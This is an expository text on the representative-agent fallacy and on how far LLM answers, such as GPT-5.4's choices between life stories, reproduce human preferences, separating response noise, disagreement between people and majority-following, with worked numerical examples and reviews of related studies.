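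The third objection applies even when the representative makes exactly the group's choices before and after the change. She can still prefer the first situation while every member of the group prefers the second. Kirman credits the first numerical example of this to Michael Jerison, who used two people with fixed shares of total income. The same thing happens with the following invented numbers.

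Ana and Ben always have equal incomes, which they spend on fuel at p euros a unit and other goods at 1 euro a unit. Ana uses one unit of other goods with each unit of fuel, so with an income of m she buys m / (p + 1) units of each. Ben buys 62 − 4p units of fuel whatever his income, and spends the rest of his money on other goods.

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of fuel | 3 euros | 8 euros |
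| Income of each person | 160 euros | 361 euros |
| Ana's fuel | 40 units | 40.1 units |
| Ben's fuel | 50 units | 30 units |

Ana would need 200 euros more to keep buying 40 units of each good, and she gets 201. Ben steadily reduces his purchases from 50 units to 30 as the price rises by 5 euros, so the rise costs him 5 × 40 = 200 euros, and he also gets 201. Both are better off in the second situation.

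Over this range of prices, a single utility maximiser would buy exactly what the two of them buy together. For her to stay equally well off, her income M must rise with each small step in the price by the size of the step times the pair's purchases:

dM/dp = M / (2(p + 1)) + 62 − 4p.

Starting from 320 euros at a price of 3, this gives 724 euros at a price of 8. The pair's joint income in the second situation is only 722 euros, so the representative prefers the first.

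The representative needs 4 euros more than the 720 that would be enough for Ana and Ben, because her compensation is split equally between them. While fuel is cheap, Ben buys more of it than Ana, so half of the compensation is more than Ana needs. She spends part of the excess on fuel, which raises the pair's purchases and therefore the compensation for the rest of the price rise. Ben is short of money at that stage, but he doesn't buy less fuel as a result.

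An LLM that reproduced the pair's total purchases at every price would reveal the representative's preference for the first situation, against the wishes of both people. Kirman's representative is inferred from total purchases rather than from people's utilities, unlike the average chooser in the longevity example, who respects unanimity.

Kirman's last objection is that fitting a single consumer to aggregate data tests a theory of behaviour and the assumption of a single consumer together, so a poor fit does not show which one is wrong. US consumption, for example, responded less to changes in income than a standard theory of saving predicted for one consumer. Some economists explained this by giving that consumer more complicated expectations about her income. Clarida obtained the same weak response from a population whose members all followed the standard theory and differed only in age.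 Similarly, an odd trade-off in an LLM's pooled answers may come from several simple personas.

### The dispute over pooled choices in psychology

The psychologists Michel Regenwetter and Maria Robinson raised the problem for experiments in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* (2017). Researchers often count how many choices agree with a theory's predictions across people and problems, or compare the majority's choice in each problem with a predicted pattern. Neither result follows from a claim about individual preferences unless the researcher also specifies how people differ and how their preferences turn into choices, and repeating the study does not supply those assumptions.

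Regenwetter and Robinson's main example concerns rare outcomes. Some participants read the probabilities of a gamble, while others learn them by drawing sample outcomes. Earlier researchers had concluded, partly from pooled choices, that people give rare outcomes too much weight after reading about them and too little after sampling. One of the original experiments used six problems under both conditions, giving 12 choices and 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of preference. Regenwetter and Robinson worked out which patterns each hypothesis allows. They allowed for people having different patterns and choosing probabilistically, then compared each hypothesis with a baseline that did not restrict the choice probabilities.

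Hertwig and Pleskac's *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap* reports the results as Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under a hypothesis than under the baseline. For the hypothesis that weighting reverses, the factors were about 300 in one experiment and at least 100 and 10 in two others. The hypothesis of equal overweighting in both conditions did far worse than the baseline in the two experiments where the computation finished. The results therefore supported the early conclusion, this time using a model that linked preferences to choices.

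Hertwig and Pleskac, whose own experiments were among those reanalysed, welcomed this result but had several objections to the method. They argue that probability weighting cannot be the whole explanation, since the two conditions also produce different choices when a gamble has two equally likely outcomes. They also object that participants who sample for themselves see different outcomes. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 5% chance of a prize has about a 60% chance of never seeing the prize (0.95¹⁰). If she ignores the prize, she may be giving the right weight to what she saw. The Bayes factors were lower in the two experiments that tried to make people sample more, but Hertwig and Pleskac consider this difference hard to interpret without a record of what each person saw.

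They also warn that a model flexible enough to capture every fluctuation in a person's choices may overfit and so predict her next choice badly. They defend simplification itself as well. Prospect theory grew out of majority choices in a small set of carefully constructed problems. Regenwetter and Robinson would count that as a faulty inference, yet prospect theory became the leading descriptive theory of risky choice.

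The reply, *The construct-behavior gap revisited* (2019), objects that the comment barely addresses the central logical point. This is largely fair, because a theory's success does not make the original inference valid, and none of the objections justifies the step from a majority to a person. But the point about sampling shows that a model of heterogeneity can also leave out the difference that matters. An LLM study has the same weakness if it gives every persona the same facts and compares the personas with people who know different things.

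In their later article, Regenwetter and colleagues applied the argument to the textbook account of prospect theory. They treated the percentages in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper as exact. In one pair of problems, 82% chose B over A and 83% chose C over D. Someone who maximises expected utility would choose either A and C or B and D. The share of people who violate expected utility could therefore be anything from 65% to 99%, depending on how many people chose both B and C.

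They repeated the calculation for 12 effects that had motivated the theory. At most 77% of people can show all 12, because one of the effects occurs in at most 77% of people. It is also possible that nobody shows all 12. Even if every effect is as common as the percentages allow, the shares of people who lack each one add up to 134%, which is enough for everyone to lack at least one. This is why every person may be an exception to prospect theory as usually described, though the calculation does not estimate how many people are.

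Errors also change the calculation. David Kellen pointed out in a commentary that some people who depart from a predicted choice do so by mistake. If 57% make that choice and everyone errs 30% of the time, the share p who really prefer it satisfies 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.57, so p is about 68%. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Reply to Commentaries*, accept the arithmetic but note that other error rates would give different figures. A constant rate of 30% cannot be right for the ten problems in question, because it would cap every majority at 70%, and three were larger. The error rate has to be estimated from data, such as repeated answers to the same problem.

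### How well the single chooser predicts

Economists keep the representative agent mainly because it is convenient. Lewbel, whom Kirman quotes, calls its use in most macroeconomic work illegitimate but doubts that anyone will give it up, since it makes the work so much simpler. Convenience is a weaker excuse in choice experiments, because a mixed logit with independent weights adds only one number per attribute, the spread of its weight across people, although the researcher needs several answers from each respondent to estimate it well.

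Scheibehenne, another commentator, offered a better defence, arguing that group-level statistics give more reliable predictions because they are less sensitive to noise. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that a die's mean of 3.5 never comes up. But the die also supports Scheibehenne's argument, because the average of 1,000 rolls will usually be within 0.1 of 3.5, and even for a single roll, 3.5 is the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

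The risk of overfitting is a good reason to combine each person's answer with the group average, but it doesn't justify using the average alone. Suppose that people's values for an extra year of life have a standard deviation of $3,000, and that each person's answer about her own value contains noise of $4,000. Predicting the group mean for everybody gives a typical error of $3,000, while relying on each person's single answer gives $4,000. The best linear prediction gives 36% of the weight to her answer and 64% to the group mean, which reduces the error to $2,400. To find those weights, the researcher has to know how much people differ and how noisy their answers are, so this remedy for overfitting requires a model of heterogeneity.

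Even for predicting the group's behaviour, a single-chooser model is reliable only under some conditions. Kirman reports Thomas Stoker's finding that a single-consumer model makes some sense in two cases, when people respond only to aggregate variables and when they all react equally to a change at the margin. Outside those cases, the model may fit the group only under the conditions in which the researcher observed it. In the food example, the model failed once income moved from one person to the other, and the probit model fitted at one attribute difference was off by 22 points at a larger one.

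### Conditions for comparing AI and human choices

An LLM does not need to have anyone's preferences to predict what share of a population will choose each option. To rely on its predictions, a researcher needs evidence that the new population has much the same mix of people as the sample, and that the new questions resemble those on which the model matched the sample's choices. The researcher could test this directly by holding back some questions and some groups of respondents.

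A claim that the model has people's average trade-offs also requires utility to be linear in the weights, because otherwise the average weights may not describe the group's average utility. The researcher has to use several answers from each respondent to separate disagreement between people from noise in each person's answers, and has to calculate the same kind of average for the model as for the people.

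The model can have the preferences that people in the group have, in the sense of step 5, if those people share one preference and differ only through error. Regenwetter and colleagues identify this as a case in which majority choices are evidence about individuals. The repeated-answer test can check whether this case holds, because τ, the measure of lasting disagreement, should then be about zero among both the people and the model's personas. A researcher who also wants to know which of two situations people would prefer should ask them or estimate each person's preferences, because the fuel example shows that even a perfect match with their total purchases can give the opposite answer.

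## A test with life stories: separating noise, disagreement and accuracy

In a May 2026 working paper, Abdel Haq and colleagues asked Americans to choose between paired life stories, showed returning respondents one of the pairs again about four weeks later, and gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4. They used the answers to estimate how often people choose at random, how much people disagree, and how reliably the model picks the life that most people prefer.

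### The stories and the choices

A research assistant wrote 28 template stories, 14 about women and 14 about men, before LLMs were widely available. Each sums up a life in three to five paragraphs, including work, family, hobbies and the cause of death. In a sample story that the survey did not use, Mia Cassopolis tours with her brothers in a folk band, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

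The researchers paired stories about people of the same sex and varied some details at random. Each protagonist died at an age between 60 and 90, in a year between 2000 and 2019, and had an income between two thirds and four thirds of a typical figure for the occupation. One story included a sentence about hardship at work in a quarter of the pairs, and one mentioned good health in a quarter. Because these details varied independently of the rest of the text, they could separate the value of a longer life from the value of, say, a happy marriage.

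The researchers recruited respondents online in the spring of 2025. In each of two waves, respondents chose one life story from each of six pairs, answering the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or failed their checks for AI-generated answers, which left 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They weighted these respondents to resemble American adults in age, gender, race, education and income.

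The researchers told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American and gave it each pair separately. In the "direct" condition it answered with a single letter, while in the "reasoned" condition it produced a chain of reasoning before choosing. The researchers ran the model before publishing their human results, so it could not have picked up the estimates from the literature.

### From four correlations to noise, disagreement and accuracy

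The estimates use four correlations between pairs of choices. Each story is about equally likely to be chosen, so each correlation equals the share of cases in which the two choices agree minus the share in which they differ.

| Direct condition | Correlation | Standard error | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person and the same person four weeks later | 0.489 | 0.019 | 74% |
| A person and another person | 0.217 | 0.043 | 61% |
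| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 asked again | 0.832 | 0.012 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 and a person | 0.326 | 0.007 | 66% |

The correlation between two people's answers is the least precise estimate, because the survey offered few opportunities to compare them. It contained 21,270 versions of the pairs, so each version went to fewer than two respondents on average.

Start with noise. Suppose that each person has a settled preference between the two lives but answers at random with probability ν. Her two answers are related only when neither is random, which happens with probability (1 − ν)². This gives

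(1 − ν)² = 0.489, so ν = 1 − √0.489 = 0.30.

People therefore behave as if 30% of their answers were random (standard error 1.4 percentage points). Half of those random answers match their preferences by chance, so people go against their own preferences about 15% of the time.

To estimate disagreement, let q be the share of people who truly prefer life A in a given pair. If we code A as +1 and B as −1, the average true preference is 2q − 1. The correlation between two people is then (1 − ν)² times the average of (2q − 1)² over all pairs of lives. Dividing by the test-retest correlation removes the noise:

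average of (2q − 1)² = 0.217 / 0.489 = 0.444.

Two people who never answered at random would have a correlation of 0.444, which means that they would agree 72% of the time.

Getting from this figure to the size of the minority requires an assumption about how q varies from pair to pair. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that it follows a symmetric Beta distribution, whose shape depends on one number, θ. A low θ means that most pairs have a clear favourite. Under this assumption the average of (2q − 1)² is 1/(2θ + 1), so

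θ = (0.489 − 0.217) / (2 × 0.217) = 0.63.

(The paper reports 0.62, presumably because it did not round the correlations first.) The average minority share is then

H = 1/2 − 2^(−2θ) / (θ·B(θ, θ)) = 0.204,

where B is the Beta function. On average, about 80% of people truly prefer one of the two lives and 20% the other. The standard error is 3.6 points.

The model's noise follows from its own test-retest correlation: 1 − √0.832 = 0.088, or 9%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. For its accuracy, the researchers assume that in each pair it either identifies the majority's preference, with probability λ, or in effect tosses a coin and sticks to the result when asked again. Its correlation with a person is then

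λ × √0.489 × √0.832 × (1 − 2H) = 0.326.

With perfect accuracy (λ = 1), the left-hand side would be 0.378. The estimate of λ is 0.326 / 0.378 = 0.86.

The paper calls this 86% the majority-following rate (λ). It excludes matches that come from guessing. Since a random guess matches the majority half the time, the model's settled answer would match it in about 93% of pairs. The standard error of λ is 11.8 points, so the data are compatible with perfect accuracy (p = 0.24) but also with a rate of 63%. In the reasoned condition, the model's noise falls to 6% and the majority-following rate rises to 92%, with a standard error of 12.5 points.

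### Why the model predicts people better than other people do

In the study, a person's choice agrees with GPT-5.4's 66% of the time and with another person's 61% of the time. A chooser who always sided with the majority would also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without resembling anyone. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the model understands people better than they understand each other.

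Suppose that nobody answers at random and that exactly 20% of people are in the minority on every pair. A majority-follower agrees with a randomly chosen person whenever that person belongs to the majority, which is 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

So a second person agrees with the first only 68% of the time. More generally, if the majority's share is m, the majority-follower's advantage is

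m − [m² + (1 − m)²] = (2m − 1)(1 − m),

which is positive whenever there is both a majority and a minority. It reaches its maximum of 12.5 points when 75% of people agree. A second person brings her own tastes to the choice, and when they differ from the majority's they usually make her a worse predictor of the first person.

In the survey, the minority is larger in some pairs than in others. Without noise, a majority-follower would agree with a person 80% of the time, and a second person would agree 72% of the time. Noise lowers these figures, and it reduces people's agreement with each other more than the model's agreement with them, because the model's answers vary less. The next table shows both effects. Its second and third rows are calculations from the study's correlations.

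| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.217 | 61% |
| Another person, if she were only as noisy as GPT-5.4 | 0.283 | 64% |
| A perfect majority-follower as noisy as GPT-5.4 | 0.378 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.326 | 66% |
| The same person, four weeks earlier | 0.489 | 74% |

Reducing the second person's noise to the model's level closes more than half of the gap. The remaining gap, between 0.283 and 0.326, is smaller than the standard error of the 0.283, about 0.056. Although GPT-5.4 agrees with people about as often as a fairly accurate majority-follower would, these correlations cannot clearly distinguish it from an American who has her own tastes and answers unusually consistently. A person's own earlier answer is still a much better guide to what she will choose than the model is.

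It is also easy for a model to have a higher correlation with a person than a second person does. Abdel Haq and colleagues repeated the exercise with six other OpenAI models, and all six did. GPT-4o mini, the weakest of them, had a correlation of 0.259, although its choices implied a value for longevity 72% below the human estimate.

The researchers write that it would be wrong to conclude that the model knows people better than people do. They offer the same two explanations, less noise and no disagreement within the model, and say that they cannot establish the preferences of specific individuals. They do not commit the representative-agent fallacy, though someone who reads only the headline result may.

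### Trade-offs against income

A model that picks the more popular life in most pairs might still trade income against longevity at a very different rate than people do. To compare the rates, the researchers regressed the choices on the differences between the two stories in income, age at death and the other randomised details, with a separate constant for each template. They then divided each weight by the weight on income. Like the pooled logit weights discussed earlier, these ratios describe the sample as if it were one chooser.

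The template constants capture everything that stays the same in a story, such as relationships, career and cause of death. A constant of 0.5 means that this content is worth about as much as a 65% higher income (50 log points), compared with the average story's. If the model valued the stories exactly as people do, plotting its 28 constants against the human ones would give a line with a slope of 1. In the direct condition, the slope is 1.00, with a standard error of 0.21, and the human constants account for 84% of the variation in the model's. In the reasoned condition, the slope is 1.28 and they account for 58%.

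This result is the study's best evidence about preferences, because it covers a wide variety of lives and the model had to get the relative values of whole stories roughly right to produce it. But the 95% confidence interval for the slope in the direct condition runs from 0.60 to 1.40, and Abdel Haq and colleagues say the exact match is probably a coincidence.

The randomised details allow fewer comparisons because people's choices did not respond measurably to the sentence about good health or to the year of birth. That leaves longevity and hardship at work. In the direct condition, the model's weight on income is 1.27 times the human weight, and its weight on longevity is 1.84 times the human weight. Dividing 1.84 by 1.27 gives about 1.45, but the ratio before rounding is slightly lower, so the model values longevity 44% more highly than people do in terms of income. For hardship at work,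 the ratio is 0.87 / 1.27, or about 0.68, so the model's valuation is 32% smaller.

Neither gap is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the confidence intervals are wide, running from −2% to +91% for longevity and from −66% to +3% for hardship. The paper says these results establish that there is an LLM whose choices quantitatively replicate human preferences for a range of life attributes. The evidence from the templates supports a rough match in the value of whole stories, but two comparisons this imprecise cannot support so strong a claim about separate attributes.

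In the reasoned condition, the gaps are +126% for longevity and +75% for hardship, and the researchers can reject equality for longevity. So reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at reproducing trade-offs. The researchers suggest that reasoning directs the model towards the most salient parts of a story, while trading a little income for a little longevity depends more on intuition.

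Majority-following could also contribute. If 60% of people always chose the longer life and 40% always chose the richer one, a regression on their pooled choices would give longevity one and a half times the weight of income. A model that always followed the majority would take the longer life every time, so it would give income zero weight. It would match the majority in every pair, but its trade-off would be infinitely far from the pooled human one. The example is extreme, and nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-5.4, but it explains how a model can predict the majority better while its trade-offs move further from the pooled human ones.

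The results for all the models show how loosely the two kinds of accuracy go together.

| Model | Majority-following rate | Slope for story values | Longevity gap | Hardship gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 86% | 1.00 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 92% | 1.28 | +126% | +75% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 1.30 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 0.90 | −72% | +34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 1.02 | −31% | −31% |
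| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | 0.64 | −51% | −45% |
| o3 | 97% | 1.76 | +42% | +76% |
| o4-mini | 91% | 1.12 | +21% | +65% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 in the direct condition follow the majority almost equally often, but GPT-4.1 values longevity 31% less than people do and GPT-5.4 values it 44% more. The model that follows the majority most often, o3, has the steepest slope for story values. GPT-4o, one of the older models, comes closest to people on longevity. All of these models come from OpenAI, so the comparison cannot show whether another developer's training would produce the same pattern.

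### The order of the stories

The order of the stories slightly influenced people's choices. It influenced GPT-5.4 about five times as strongly in the direct condition, and in the opposite direction. In the reasoned condition, the effect was 1.7 times as strong as in people and in the same direction. The regression includes a term for order, which removes the average effect from the estimated trade-offs.

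The order within each pair can also affect the decomposition. If the repeated pairs kept their original order, a tendency to pick one position would look like consistency and raise the model's test-retest correlation. The decomposition would then count the resulting choices as failures to identify the majority, because they are stable but unrelated to what people prefer. So part of the gap between 86% and 100% may come from position rather than from misjudging people's tastes.

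In an earlier check with GPT-4o, Abdel Haq and colleagues reversed the order of the stories and recorded the model's probability of choosing each one. The probability changed by about 11% on average when the model had been at least 80% certain, and by about 28% when it had been less than 60% certain. Order therefore matters most in close comparisons, which are also the most informative about a trade-off.

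### Telling the model who is choosing

A majority-follower could improve its predictions by learning who belongs to the minority. The researchers tried to help GPT-5.4 do this by adding each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children to the prompt. In another version, they also added the respondent's answers to eight attitude questions, such as whether a long life is very important to them and whether they would work extra for more pay.

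In the direct condition, the correlation with the respondent's choices rose from 0.326 to 0.330 with demographics and to 0.356 with attitudes as well. In the reasoned condition, it rose from 0.356 to 0.360, then fell to 0.331. Agreement never changed by more than about one and a half percentage points.

The model did use the information. In the direct condition, its choices with demographics and attitudes had a correlation of 0.65 with its original choices, compared with 0.83 when the researchers repeated the original prompt. But the new choices were not much closer to those of the people described. The estimated trade-offs did not improve consistently either. In the reasoned condition, adding demographics and attitudes reduced the longevity gap from 126% to 64%, but the slope for story values fell from 1.28 to 0.41.

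The extra information also made the model noisier, which could have hidden some improvement. Under the study's noise model, dividing each correlation by the square root of the model's test-retest correlation corrects for this. After the correction, the highest correlation is 0.41, for the reasoned condition with demographics. Always choosing the majority option, without knowing anything about the respondent, would also give 0.41, while always choosing each respondent's true preference would give 0.70. Most of the possible improvement would come from knowing how individuals differ, and these prompts achieved little of it.

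The researchers suggest that many training texts reveal little about their writers, so a model may not learn how people's characteristics relate to their preferences. The chosen characteristics may also be poor predictors of choices between life stories. Fitting a statistical model to some respondents' choices, then testing how well it predicts other respondents' choices from the same information, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

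### How much depends on the assumptions

The estimates of 30%, 20% and 86% depend on assumptions about noise and heterogeneity, as the tests by O'Donoghue and colleagues do.

The decomposition assumes that everyone answers at random equally often, whatever the pair. The researchers take from *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) the idea that people sometimes follow their preferences and otherwise choose at random. But that study, which used the choices of 1,224 Canadian high school seniors in 55 tasks with real payoffs, found that mistakes became more common when the tasks were complex, when little was at stake and when the students were tired. Switching from the more complex design to the simpler one raised the median student's likelihood of making enough effort by 30%.

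The decomposition overstates disagreement when some people are more careless than others. Careful people give consistent answers when asked twice, which raises the test-retest correlation, but when two different people are compared, one of them is often careless. If half the respondents answered at random 13% of the time and the other half 53% of the time, the test-retest correlation would still be 0.489, but the minority share would be 19% instead of 20%, which hardly matters. If 49% of respondents never answered at random and everyone else always did, the minority share would be only 3%, but this extreme case is implausible because people who rushed were excluded.

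Differences in noise between pairs create a bias in the opposite direction. People probably answer more randomly when two lives seem about equally good, and Belzil and Jagelka allow for people being unsure of their own preferences even at full effort. If these are also the pairs on which people disagree most, noise hides some of the disagreement and the true minority share is above 20%. Without an estimate of how noise varies from pair to pair, we cannot tell which bias is larger.

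The Beta distribution has more influence on the results. Random labelling of the stories justifies its symmetry, but not its shape. The correlations alone show only that the average of (2q − 1)² is 0.444. If every pair had a minority of the same size, that size would be 17%, and the majority-following rate would fall to 77%. If instead people were unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the average minority would be 28%. Given the model's correlation with people, this second case would require a majority-following rate of 115%, which is impossible. The largest average minority compatible with all four correlations is 24%. These calculations ignore sampling error, which widens the range.

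The 86% estimate also assumes that the model's failures are unrelated to how divided people are. But GPT-5.4 seems more likely to miss the majority on close pairs than on lopsided ones. If so, the 86% overstates how often the model identifies the majority across all pairs, because failures on close pairs barely reduce its correlation with people. Nearly half of people disagree with the majority on those pairs anyway.

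### Whether the same people are always in the minority

The decomposition does not connect a person's preference in one pair with her preference in another. Abdel Haq and colleagues begin by giving each person a complete set of preferences over lives, but the decomposition uses only her type for each pair, meaning the life she truly prefers in that pair. Her type stays the same when she sees the pair again. However, a person who gives up income for longevity in one pair is no more likely to do so in the next, because the model of her choices includes no trade-off specific to her.

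Following the majority's choices doesn't reveal whether the same people dissent each time. Suppose two populations choose between a longer life and a richer one, without noise. In the first, 80% of people always want the longer life and 20% always want the richer one. In the second, 80% want the longer life in each pair, but a different 20% dissent each time. All the correlations in the decomposition are the same for both populations, and a chooser who follows the majority behaves the same way in both.

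That chooser has exactly the preferences of four in five people in the first population, but may have those of very few in the second. Respondents who completed both waves saw eleven different pairs. If dissent were independent from pair to pair, only about 9% of them (0.8¹¹) would side with the majority every time. The estimated 20% minority share is compatible with either population, so it doesn't show whether step 5 of the inference, from the average to individual people, is nearly right or badly wrong.

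Real people probably lie somewhere in between. The attitude questions suggest that they have some lasting differences. Respondents rated how well "Living a long life is very important to me" described them on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.4, and the correlation between the two waves was 0.79. This question measures an attitude rather than a trade-off, but the attitude is probably related to which lives people choose.

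The survey can provide better evidence, because it links up to twelve choices to each respondent. Chandra and colleagues (2025) registered a companion study, *Living Large or Long*, to estimate from such choices how preferences for longevity are distributed across the population and how they vary with respondents' characteristics. Luttmer (2024) had described the same aim in a seminar abstract. Abdel Haq and colleagues say that the human responses yield a distribution of trade-offs between income and longevity, and cite the companion study as an unpublished manuscript, but they use the pooled estimates in their comparison with GPT-5.4. Placing the model's trade-off within the human distribution would show how many people share it. Doing this for several attributes at once would show whether the same people share the model's trade-off on each one.

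## What reduced variance in a model's choices reveals

GPT-5.4 repeated its own choices between life stories more reliably than people repeated theirs. Other studies have also found that LLMs' answers vary less than people's. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies that simulate groups of people with LLMs. Fewer than half assessed how much behaviour varied, and most of those found less variation than in human populations. The paper describes the models as acting like an "average persona". That label doesn't explain the low variance, which has several possible causes, some of them unrelated to preferences.

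### Variance within choosers and between them

Suppose that person i would pick option A with probability p_i if a researcher kept asking her the same question. The group's choice share for A is the average of these probabilities, P. Code A as 1 and B as 0. One answer from a randomly chosen person then has a variance of P(1 − P), which splits into two parts:

P(1 − P) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The first part is the average variance within each chooser, or response noise. The second is the variance between choosers, or heterogeneity. The equation holds because the first part equals P − E[p²] and the second equals E[p²] − P², so the E[p²] terms cancel when the parts are added.

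| Group with a 50% share for A | Within choosers | Between choosers | A chooser changes her answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| Two equal camps that never waver | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Two equal camps that each err 10% of the time | 0.09 | 0.16 | 18% |

At a 50% share the total is always 0.25, so only repeated answers can distinguish these groups. Someone who picks A with probability p changes her answer between two askings with probability 2p(1 − p), so the variance within choosers is half the average rate at which people change their answers. The total variance is half the rate at which two different people disagree. (The measure of lasting disagreement τ is four times Var(p), because it codes answers as +1 and −1.)

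For the life-story survey, this gives a total variance of 0.196 for a typical pair of stories, of which 0.128 is noise and 0.068 is lasting disagreement. GPT-5.4 had a variance of 0.042, which is 0.154 below the human total. The absence of disagreement accounts for 0.068 of this gap, and lower noise accounts for the other 0.086. A single American who answered repeatedly would still have had three times the model's variance, although some of her changes over four weeks might be real changes of mind.

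### Five explanations of low variance

The simplest explanation for the reduced variance is that the researcher has sampled one chooser many times. Sixty runs of a model share one choice probability, p, so Var(p) is zero whatever the model prefers. One person who answered the survey 60 times would usually vary less than 60 people too, so the right comparison is with one person's repeated answers. If the model varies about as much as that person does, the reduced variance needs no further explanation.

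The model may also have less response noise than a person. In a logit, less noise makes choice shares more extreme but leaves trade-offs unchanged. If this explains the reduced variance, the model will change its answers less often than a single person does, and one set of trade-offs will still predict its choices in new or reworded questions.

A majority-follower has low variance because it picks the more popular option whether 55% or 95% of people prefer it. In the earlier example of three people with different rankings, most prefer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X. A majority-follower would make the same circular choices, which would clearly distinguish it from a chooser with one ranking and little noise.

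Training can concentrate a model's output on common answers. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then usually post-train it to produce responses that people rate highly. In a standard formulation, post-training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(r/β), where r is the first answer's advantage in reward and β sets the penalty for departing from the base model. If r/β is 2 and the base model picks answer A over answer B 60% of the time, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 11.1 and its share rises to 92%. A researcher could detect this by putting the same questions to the base and post-trained versions of one model at the same temperature, including questions on which people have no common answer. If the post-trained model's answers are still more concentrated on those questions, it cannot simply be following a human majority.

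Finally, the reduced variance may come from the settings. A low temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely. A prompt that contains the model's earlier answers can keep later ones consistent with them, and a request to reason first can also change the distribution. A researcher can identify these effects by changing one setting at a time while keeping the model fixed. Unlike lowering the temperature, training can change which answer is most likely. If the base model picks A only 40% of the time, the training in the example raises A to 83%, whereas a lower temperature would make A less common.

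Several of these causes can operate together, and most studies can rule out only some of them.

### Matching the mean without the spread

In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs' answers with those in an unpublished Korean survey from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The survey's 52 respondents, all in their twenties, imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift with one of three brands. For each promotion, they decided whether to buy, which brand and how many packs. Ten models answered on behalf of each respondent, five times per promotion. The prompts gave the respondent's circumstances, habits and percentage ratings of the three brands.

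The researchers compared distributions of the number of packs using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of packs by which answers would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. They also calculated it for two simple predictors built from the human data. One predicts the pooled human distribution regardless of the promotion. The other assigns every respondent the exact human mean for each promotion.

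| Predictor of the number of packs | Average error in the mean | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human distribution | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Exact mean for everyone | 0 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2.63 | 2.98 |

The predictor with perfect means but no spread is four times as far from the human distributions as the pooled distribution, which ignores the promotion. No model came closer than the pooled distribution. Of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error in the mean, but three others were closer to the human distributions. Moon and colleagues write that every model falls between these two simple predictors, but in their results GPT-4.1 nano and a small Llama model are further from the human distributions than the predictor with no spread.

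They interpret this as a collapse of spread, but the distance also includes error in the mean and must be at least as large as that error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean was off by 1.43 packs, which could account for nearly all of its distance of 1.47. The evidence for a collapse is stronger for Qwen3-VL-8B, where at least 1.08 packs of the distance must come from the shape of the distribution if the distance and the error in the mean were calculated from the same answers. That is uncertain, because two models in the study have a distance smaller than their error in the mean, which is impossible for a single set of answers.

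When the choice was whether to buy at all, four models bought every time. This put them within 5 percentage points of the human rate on average, so people must have bought in about 95% of cases. A model that always followed the majority would have done the same, and so would one that had learned that people in shopping scenarios usually buy something. We can't tell these explanations apart when nearly everyone makes the same choice.

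The models did best on the choice of brand. Five of the ten came closer to the human shares than the pooled distribution did, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was about five times as close. Moon and colleagues suggest that the models were familiar with links between promotions and brands from their training data. Another likely reason is that the prompts included each respondent's brand preferences, so the researchers had already supplied the differences between people.

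Each model answered five times for every respondent and promotion, so its variance could be split into variation within and between respondent profiles. Moon and colleagues pool the five runs instead. The human variance cannot be split this way because people answered each question only once.

### Low variance on questions that divide people

Contested questions are a better test of majority-following. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine LLMs released in 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, using scenarios from earlier experiments with people. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank, how many relatives depended on them, or several of these. Each model answered the same 14 scenarios 60 times.

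Across the scenarios, 17% of people's answers went against the human majority. The models went against their own most common answer in only 0.2% to 6.2% of cases, but that answer sometimes differed from the human majority's. When the patients differed only in their number of dependants, Claude 3.5 Haiku most often chose the patient with fewer, while most people chose the one with more.

Dickerson and colleagues then used scenarios that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, along with others in which one patient was better in every respect. They had answers from 150 people, and each model answered every question 30 times. When one patient was clearly better, people usually agreed more than 90% of the time, and the models made the same choice. In several of the divisive scenarios, most models favoured the patient whom most people had rejected. For example, they often didn't let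 a patient's children outweigh a larger number of serious crimes. Low variance in those scenarios therefore can't come from accurately following the majority.

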